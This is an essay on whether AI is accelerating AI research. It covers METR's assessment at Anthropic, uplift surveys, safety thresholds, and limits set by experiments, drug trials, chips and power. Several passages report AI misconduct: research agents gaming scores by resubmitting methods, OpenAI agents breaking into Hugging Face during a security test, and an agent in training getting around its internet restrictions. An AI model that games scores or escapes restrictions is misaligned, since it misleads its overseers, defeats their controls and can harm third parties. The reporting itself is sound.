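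In April, Anthropic published a test comparing two human researchers with a team of AI agents. Both groups looked for ways to have a weaker model supervise the training of a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weaker model's performance and that of the stronger model trained on correct answers. The researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, and the agents closed 97%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and their result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

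Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agents needed people to give them a research direction. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and both groups did about equally well. But people had already chosen the problems and the benchmarks, and every agent was given a survey of what had worked before, which the agents mostly followed. On the problem of agreeing with users' mistakes, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach.

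In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% in an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This resembles one step of I. J. Good's loop, because a weaker model helped to make a stronger one. However, the training improved the stronger model's behaviour on the ten known problems and did not make it more capable.

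The same model could do so well here and so badly with Kirgis and colleagues largely because it got different feedback on poor ideas. Chen's agents got a score soon after each attempt and could see which methods had scored higher. Kirgis's agents got written criticism and had to work out for themselves whether to make a small repair or start again. The software also differed. Chen's agents began every attempt in a fresh session with notes on what they had tried, which may have made it easier to change course. Nobody has yet tested how much each difference matters.

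Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. Mistakes are harder to catch when there is no score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated safety research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

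### Judgement

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement more directly. It took 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

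Because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly, these figures do not show that Claude's judgement is better than a researcher's. The improvement over five months is more informative, although a judge from the same model family may rate answers like its own more highly.

The new METR tests are less encouraging. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good test means deciding what evidence would answer a question, which is close to what Kirgis's agents could not do.

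AI systems can now do most of the remaining work once someone has chosen a research question and a way to score the answers. They write the code, run the experiments, and search for improvements faster than a person can. They can also reproduce published results. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun the analysis behind a paper, success rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. AI systems can also suggest sensible first ideas, but it remains doubtful whether they can choose questions worth asking or recognise when to abandon an unproductive line of research.

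How much this weakness would hold back AI progress depends on what kind of work produces that progress. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it. If so, machines are already suited to much of the work. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is like this. Even routine research involves deciding which experiments to run, and an agent that keeps pursuing a dead end uses up computing power that other experiments need.

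## Measurements inside AI companies

A test with a fixed task can show what an AI system does well, but not whether the company that built it is now making faster progress. Finding that out requires comparing the company's models over several years and working out why they improved. Outsiders could hardly do this before the summer of 2026, because AI companies keep their newest models, computing budgets and research methods secret.

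### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

That summer Anthropic opened many of its records to METR, the non-profit that ran the developer trials. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse data.

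Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staff, staff surveys, and records of its spending on running AI agents. In a few cases it withheld information it considered too sensitive, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary that quotes much of METR's text. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR chose its own methods and drew its own conclusions, but it relied on Anthropic's measurements.

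Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

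The missing evidence would not have settled everything. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it.

### About twice as fast

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. A task is well specified if someone can state it clearly and grade the result, automatically or with a language model. METR had thought such an acceleration unlikely because progress had diminishing returns and depended on more compute, so some other input would have to grow remarkably fast.

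The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval leaves out some important sources of error. Brinsa explains that it covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models to include. The result also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, so Chalmers's warning about scales of intelligence applies here too. When a new model solves ten tasks that no earlier model could, its advance is small if those tasks are only slightly harder than the ones before them and large if they are much harder. Under other assumptions about difficulty, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally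 well.

METR also worries that Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like a speedup. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR says this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

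On the other hand, METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further and that the AECI has at times understated how much more useful the models became in practice. So the evidence favours a real acceleration, but "twice as fast" is a judgement in the middle of a wide range, and some of the evidence for it is secret.

### Why the public trend looks steadier

The change is much harder to see outside the company. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The first of these came out in 2024, a year before the change at Anthropic. According to figures Epoch AI published in September 2026, the best public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September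 2024, and the pace did not double in October 2025.

Part of the explanation is that the public line leaves out models that only Anthropic's staff can use. METR's report covers three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says they finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that all three are better than any model the public has seen. METR dated models by when most employees could use them, so an advance appears in its data months before it could appear in Epoch AI's.

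A delay like this can hide an acceleration only for a while. If Anthropic released every model six months after its staff got it, the public line would also steepen, but in April 2026 instead of October 2025. The difference would last only if the company held models back for longer and longer, or never released some of them.

The unreleased models matter more for deciding whether progress jumped once or sped up. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend line, which rose by 13.6 points a year, putting it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above the line. Mowshowitz writes that one could argue from the public models alone that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. He thinks that argument fails once the newest internal models are included, because scores kept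 rising quickly after the jump.

But the unreleased models raise the estimate only slightly. Anthropic had already reported a speedup of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document that accompanied the model's release. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Most of the difference from the public trend must therefore have another cause.

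The most likely explanation is that Epoch AI's line follows the best model from any company, so a company that starts behind doesn't move the line until it overtakes the leader, however quickly it improves. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on the public index and that their best released models are now almost level. He sees at least some chance that Anthropic's line is steeper because the company was catching up and changed its focus. If so, Anthropic's line should flatten now that it has almost caught up. If AI is driving the acceleration, the public frontier should become steeper as Anthropic and others release the models they now use internally.

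### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because Anthropic's use of it grew no faster than before. Rodriguez says that a wave of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but could not explain why it lasted so long. METR's best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025.

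The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public version. Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because programming each idea took a day or two, and that AI now lets them try many more. That makes people more productive but also uses more experimental compute, and it would be hard to say how much of the result to credit to each.

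The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a rival explanation. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because companies also spend money on researchers, data and experiments. Nobody outside can check METR's guess, but METR saw internal figures for several of these inputs and the economists did not, which is a reason to give the guess some weight.

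A company's pace can double without AI alone having doubled it. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. With the same share of a total speedup of 1.3 times, AI alone would have raised it to only about 1.24 times.

### Why a twelvefold uplift can mean a doubled pace

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji on how much faster AI made them at their own work. The average answer in October for the best internal model was about 12 times, double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, The Indian Express reports.

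Suppose a researcher spends five weeks of a ten-week project writing code and studying results, and the other five waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the researcher's work 12 times as fast, that work takes about three days. The waiting still takes five weeks, so the whole project takes about five and a half weeks. The researcher can correctly report a twelvefold uplift even though the project goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

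People can work on other projects while they wait, but this makes up for only part of the lost time, because those projects are often worth less than the ones they would have chosen anyway. Ten quick experiments may also produce nothing that improves the next model, and a team can end up with more results than it has time to think about.

The polls may also be wrong about the individuals. METR treats them as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because developers in its 2025 trial thought they were working faster when they were actually slower. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already found that a more formal survey at the company gave little evidence about the risk from automated research, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

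### Why a doubled pace may not sustain itself

A company that has doubled its pace of progress may or may not speed up again. Suppose it used to gain ten points a year on a capabilities index, and a new AI system makes its research twice as fast, so the next ten points take six months. If the resulting better models don't speed up research further, every later ten-point gain also takes six months. Progress is twice as fast as before but no longer accelerating. If ideas also get harder to find, the intervals grow to seven months, then eight, and the company loses part of its speedup.

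Acceleration would continue only if each ten-point gain sped up research enough to shorten the next interval, to five months, then four, then three. It would be self-sustaining only if the intervals kept shrinking even if the company stopped hiring and buying chips. Anthropic kept hiring and buying chips during the period that METR studied, so a doubled pace does not show whether each new point adds the 15% to research productivity that Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop needs.

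METR looked for bottlenecks that could stop the pace from rising further. It saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It also saw no strong diminishing returns, and concluded that there was a significant risk of still faster acceleration. METR has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic removed the analysis from the public version.

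METR's staff also heard that AI mostly speeds up research by helping people, though there were some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. This affects how far the acceleration can go. While people direct the work, their attention limits how many projects can run at once, however many copies of an AI system the company can afford. If AI directed the work too, that limit would disappear, and the number of experiments the company's computers can run would matter more.

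### What the companies count

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

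METR's Thomas Kwa finds that eight times as much code would more than double a researcher's output in every standard economic model he tries, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old (Kwa 2026). To see roughly why, suppose that 1% more code increases research output by a third of a percent, with everything else unchanged. Eight times the code then doubles research output. The gain is smaller if the new code is longer or less useful than the old, and other people at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. His estimate also applies to individual researchers, so it has the same problem with waiting time as the Slack polls.

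Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring how much research AI does. In a September post on the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise the work Claude leads, so the figure is compatible with what METR heard, that AI mainly assists people. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and nobody outside the company has repeated them.

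OpenAI announced in the same month that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI based this assessment on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

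OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, estimates that between March and October the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

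These rates are much lower than benchmarks suggest. If agents succeed on nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% time horizon on OpenAI's real work is roughly three hours. On METR's newest test tasks, the best models reportedly manage about a working week. Naam estimates that agents at OpenAI can handle tasks of about 16 minutes with an 80% success rate, after adjusting the data in their favour for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Google DeepMind published comparable data for a single period when it announced Gemini 4 Argon, from which he estimates about nine minutes. Estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's tests would be 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

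Naam adds that the 80% figure at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. This is consistent with the rapid gains on longer tasks, because agents can learn to finish many more long jobs while still failing at one short job in five. With frequent small failures, a person has to keep checking the agents' work, which limits how much anyone can hand over. Naam's evidence is therefore a strong reason not to read test results as a measure of automated research. But it does not show that AI adds little, since an agent that fails half the time can still save a great deal of work if it is cheap to run and its output is easy to check.

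OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If a team with agents and 60% of its people gets as much done as a full team without agents, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, which is far below 12. The question is hypothetical, but researchers had to weigh AI against something they value.

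Researchers' use of AI is also rising quickly. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices the company charges customers, up 62% from September. The heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth a day, about double the September level. Cunningham and colleagues' check on the loop depends on the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems, and these figures suggest that this share is growing fast at OpenAI. The share can't be calculated from them, because customer prices differ from OpenAI's own computing costs.

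In November GPT-6.2 Astra also became the first released model that OpenAI rated "High" for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz quotes its system card and describes the tests, in which the model had to find out why research experiments at OpenAI had failed, write faster code for a chip, shorten the training of a small language model, improve a trained model within a fixed budget, and build models from competition data. He thinks these tests don't give a full picture by themselves but are good enough when combined with experience from using the model inside the company.

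OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework defines its "High" level as help equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The next level, "Critical", includes a sustained fivefold speedup over 2024's rate of progress. The rating for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore indicates a large gain in help for researchers, but one well short of an intelligence explosion.

### Anthropic's threshold

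Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development more closely.

Anthropic's August risk report said the speedup from AI was significant but less than twofold. METR also read the private version, which was less definite and, Brinsa reports, gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe,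 but finds it plausible that they had already produced a twofold speedup.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic still did not claim a factor of two in September, when the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in response to her colleagues' report that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned public share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the explanation that the decision was based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.

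Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the system card covers only Mythos 5.2, while the filing reflects how Anthropic thinks its research will progress. The filing shows that Anthropic expects the speedup to continue and is willing to tell investors so, but it contains no new measurement of the current pace. McCandlish had promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy.

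## Limits set by experiments, factories and human decisions

Anthropic's announcement concerns the pace of AI research at one company. I. J. Good expected superhuman machines to go on to solve the problems of science and technology in general. That is a separate step, because most technologies depend on work that takes time however clever the researcher is, such as running clinical trials, building chip factories and getting other people's consent.

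### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, criticized "thinkism" in a 2008 essay of that name on his blog, The Technium. He defined it as the belief that people can solve a problem just by thinking about it cleverly enough. He was answering a scenario in which a new AI learns to design proteins within hours, emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later has the parts of a tiny machine that builds better machines. Kelly replied that nobody could work out how cells age by reading everything ever published about them, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Someone has to do the experiments, which have to wait for cells to grow. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles.

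Vinge thought humans outpace natural selection because they can test ideas in a model. Nobody has a good model for the problems in Kelly's examples, so researchers have to try things out in the real world, much as natural selection does. Thinking faster with a bad model doesn't help, as happened with the programs that learned to exploit errors in their own simulated games.

Part of the scenario has since come true. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), estimate that this would in some ways have taken experimenters millions of years of work. A good model can replace many experiments once enough experiments have gone into making it, and AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had determined over about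 fifty years. Six years after its breakthrough, nobody has built the tiny machine.

Kelly concluded that readers could relax, which is more than his argument supports. He accepted that a superhuman AI would probably speed up discovery significantly. His objection rules out a transformation within days, but decades of progress might still happen in a few years.

### How fast a drug could go

As with the researcher waiting on experiments, a ten-year project that is nine-tenths thinking can go at most ten times as fast. The limit for a new drug is much lower. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) gives average times for each stage, based on data from 2000 to 2018. After laboratory and animal tests, a typical phase 1 trial checks safety in about 50 people, a phase 2 trial looks for signs of benefit in about 235, and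 a phase 3 trial measures the benefit in about 630. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then reviews the results. Stages can overlap, so the table counts the months from the start of one to the start of the next.

| Stage | Months now | Laboratory stage instant | Review instant too | Trials also twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phase 1 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 8.3 |
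| Phase 2 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 13.6 |
| Phase 3 | 25.9 | 25.9 | 25.9 | 13.0 |
| FDA review | 16.2 | 16.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 117.1 | 85.9 | 69.7 | 34.9 |
| Speedup | | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 3.4 times |

The second column is already generous, since animals and cell cultures also take time to respond to a drug. The table leaves out the search for a promising molecule. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* cites an older estimate of four and a half years for that search and about thirteen and a half for the whole process. By that estimate, development would be only about twice as fast even if everything except the trials became instant.

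The trials could get shorter, though. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) covers 405 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020. The median time from the first human trial to approval was 8.3 years, but the lung cancer drug osimertinib took 984 days. A cystic fibrosis drug took 1,043 days, while the same company's earlier drugs for the disease had each taken more than 2,000. After adjustment for several other factors, drugs that received accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on early evidence of benefit, took about three years less than others. Osimertinib and the cystic fibrosis drug are unusual, but they show that human researchers can complete a trial programme in about a third of the usual time.

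Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. This fits the statistics, since the number of patients needed to detect a benefit varies roughly with the inverse square of its size. A drug with three times the benefit needs about a ninth as many patients. But a trial also has to last until the benefit appears. If a drug is meant to prevent dementia ten years later, recruiting fewer patients won't give an answer sooner, unless doctors find an early sign that reliably predicts the disease.

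The COVID-19 vaccines show both how fast a trial programme can go and what limits it. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and US regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Governments had paid for factories in advance and many people were catching the virus, so the trials produced results unusually quickly. Even then, making and testing the vaccine took up nearly all of the time.

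More intelligence could also bring more drugs without making any one of them arrive sooner. Only about one in eight drugs that enter human trials wins approval, according to Sertkaya and colleagues. If AI could choose candidates so well that half succeeded, the same number of candidates would yield four times as many medicines. Companies could also test more candidates at once. Medicine might then change little for several years before a great many new drugs arrived in a short time.

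### Returns to intelligence

Amodei accepts much of Kelly's argument, but thinks it leaves room for very fast progress. He borrows a question from economics, which is how much one more unit of an input adds when the other inputs stay the same. An air force with too few planes gains nothing from more pilots. Amodei asks the same about intelligence, and lists five things that could limit its value:

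- the speed of the outside world, including cells, animals and machinery
- missing data, such as results from a collider that nobody has built
- complexity, since some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead
- people, through their laws, their habits and the harm that experiments could do them
- the laws of physics

He expects AI to run into these limits at first and to find ways around many of them later. For instance, it might develop tests on cells in a dish to replace experiments on live animals.

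Amodei guesses that AI could make major biological discoveries at least ten times as frequent, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. Arguably, more than half of progress in biology comes from about one discovery a year, usually a new tool such as gene editing or a better microscope. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. He also thinks many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.

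The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. Researchers noticed the odd repeated DNA in 1987, but nobody showed by experiment that bacteria use it against viruses until 2007, and a team turned it into a programmable tool for cutting DNA in 2012. So for most of the 25 years, biologists didn't know what the system did. A brilliant researcher might have guessed its purpose and proposed the right experiment much earlier, which would support Amodei, but someone would still have had to run the experiment.

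Amodei is very sceptical that a century of biology could fit into one year. Some experiments have to be done in sequence because each depends on the results of the one before, and finishing in a year would require too many of them to succeed the first time.

Running experiments in parallel can remove some of this waiting, but it takes more experiments. Suppose a question takes ten rounds of experiments, each with two possible results that call for different next steps. A laboratory that waits for every result does ten experiments in ten rounds. If it instead prepares for every possibility five rounds ahead, it runs 31 experiments at once, uses the results to find where to continue, and then runs another 31. It finishes five times as fast but does 62 experiments. To finish in a single round, it would need 1,023. Better judgement would reduce these numbers by ruling out unlikely results in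 advance, so an AI that chose experiments well would gain more from running many at once. The method fails where one experiment physically needs the product of another, such as a mouse bred from an earlier mouse.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse extend the argument to technology as a whole. They estimate that total research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over a decade for that decade to bring as much technological progress as a century at the recent pace. Their growth model allows for ideas getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating one another's work. In their conservative scenario, AI stops gaining from larger training runs and doesn't speed up its own development, but research effort still rises ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

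They then consider objections like Kelly's. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they round the requirement up to a thousandfold and multiply it by ten. Their forecast still far exceeds this, so they conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

This allowance is enough only if extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. In the earlier example where thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, research output can at most double, so a safety margin in thinking of any size adds almost nothing.

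Forethought has better replies than its argument about the margin. Researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments and analysing the results. They could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. There would be strong reasons to build more laboratories too, at first with human workers directed by AI systems and later with robots. If all this happened, experiments would no longer be a fixed input. But building laboratories takes time, so this reply is stronger for the later years of the decade than for the early ones.

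MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that the pace of progress is an average, so the slowest fields don't set it. If half of all fields kept their present pace and the other half went 19 times as fast, the average would still be ten times as fast. But it matters which fields speed up. A century of progress in number theory would do little for someone with cancer, and fast fields often need data from slow ones.

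### Checking a proof and studying an enzyme

Mathematics should be among the fastest fields, since checking a proof needs no laboratory. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an internal AI system's proof that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time under the equations that describe how fluids move. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI also published a version that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved but noted controversy around the result.

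The controversy is mostly about credit and conduct. Before OpenAI released its proof, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that rival mathematicians had published machine-checkable proofs of their own result. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believe OpenAI's proof is technically correct. They had expected this problem to be the next of the famous prize problems to be solved, so the result doesn't show that AI has moved far ahead of the field.

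The results in the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published in October, written by the same unreleased model, are less certain. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many come with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI warned the rest may contain errors. A Lean check establishes that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

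Even in mathematics, people need time to understand and check a result. The Navier–Stokes manuscript is 166 pages long, and Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that it "is not written for humans" and that mathematicians have so far learned little from it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, waits at least two years after publication to see whether mathematicians accept it. Engineers already use the equations every day, and a proof that they can break down does not by itself improve an aircraft. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University expects deeper insight into the equations to lead to better models of turbulence, but people or other AI systems would first have to learn from the proof. Faster mathematics may therefore do little for technology until somebody finds a use for the results.

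A case from biology is less clear. Anthropic announced on 23 September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026). The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. The public reports don't establish whether Claude needed those findings. If it did, it quickly interpreted data that had taken people years to collect, but if it would have found the system without them, the case supports Amodei's view that discoveries remain to be made from existing knowledge.

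AI also has less to learn from in biology. Chan and colleagues note that an AI system can test a change to its own code and quickly see the result, while advances in biology may have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback. They expect that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and computer security long before it does in general.

### Chips, power and three kinds of explosion

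How much factories matter depends on what AI is improving. Forethought distinguishes three kinds of intelligence explosion. The first involves only software and runs on existing chips. The second also includes chip technology and can often use existing factories, though a batch of advanced chips takes about three months to make and a new design usually needs testing and correction. The third also includes chip production and requires new factories, machines and power stations.

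New chip factories take years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first Arizona factory in April 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. A company that started a similar factory on the day a software explosion began would wait about three and a half years for its first chips. By then, in the earlier example of accelerating progress with an *r* of 1.2, algorithmic efficiency would have risen more than 100,000-fold. New factories would therefore add little to a fast software explosion. They matter more if the software loop fades and further progress depends on more chips. Factories also depend on their suppliers, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns on chips.

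Electricity is harder to get quickly than money. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. But Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the largest operating AI data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

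Companies can get around some of this delay. xAI set up its first Colossus data centre in 122 days in 2024 by using an existing factory building and bringing in its own gas turbines. But turbine factories have limited capacity, so this may not work for every company at once. Forethought thinks training compute could still grow about 10,000-fold over a decade before power ran short. That is about 2.5-fold a year, compared with 4.5-fold recently, so on this estimate limits on power would slow the growth of AI well before stopping it.

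In the longer run, robots might build factories, power stations and more robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an industrial explosion, and compare robots with solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity rose more than 100,000-fold. The price therefore fell by about 27% with each doubling of capacity. If robot prices fell at the same rate, making robots ten times cheaper would take about 150 times as many of them. Better designs could reduce that number, but part of the saving comes from experience in making and installing things, which nobody can get by thinking. People would also have to help build the first generations of robots, so Forethought expects a gradual start.

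### Slow adoption

A finished technology changes little until people use it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

The gap exists even in software, where there is nothing to manufacture. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of new software by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. People have to decide what to release, and users have limited attention. This affects AI companies less than most, because they are the first users of their own models. Slow adoption elsewhere would affect them mainly by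 lowering their revenue.

These limits can also make fast progress more dangerous. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. Viruses copy themselves, but people have to manufacture vaccines, ship them and give them to one patient at a time.

### Pauses and calls to slow down

David Chalmers thought a decision to stop was the most likely obstacle to an explosion, and in 2026 AI companies stopped some of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, which had found similar incidents in its own tests, stopped outside security evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

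OpenAI's second pause was broader. After an agent in training got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, so the public waited only weeks longer for a new model.

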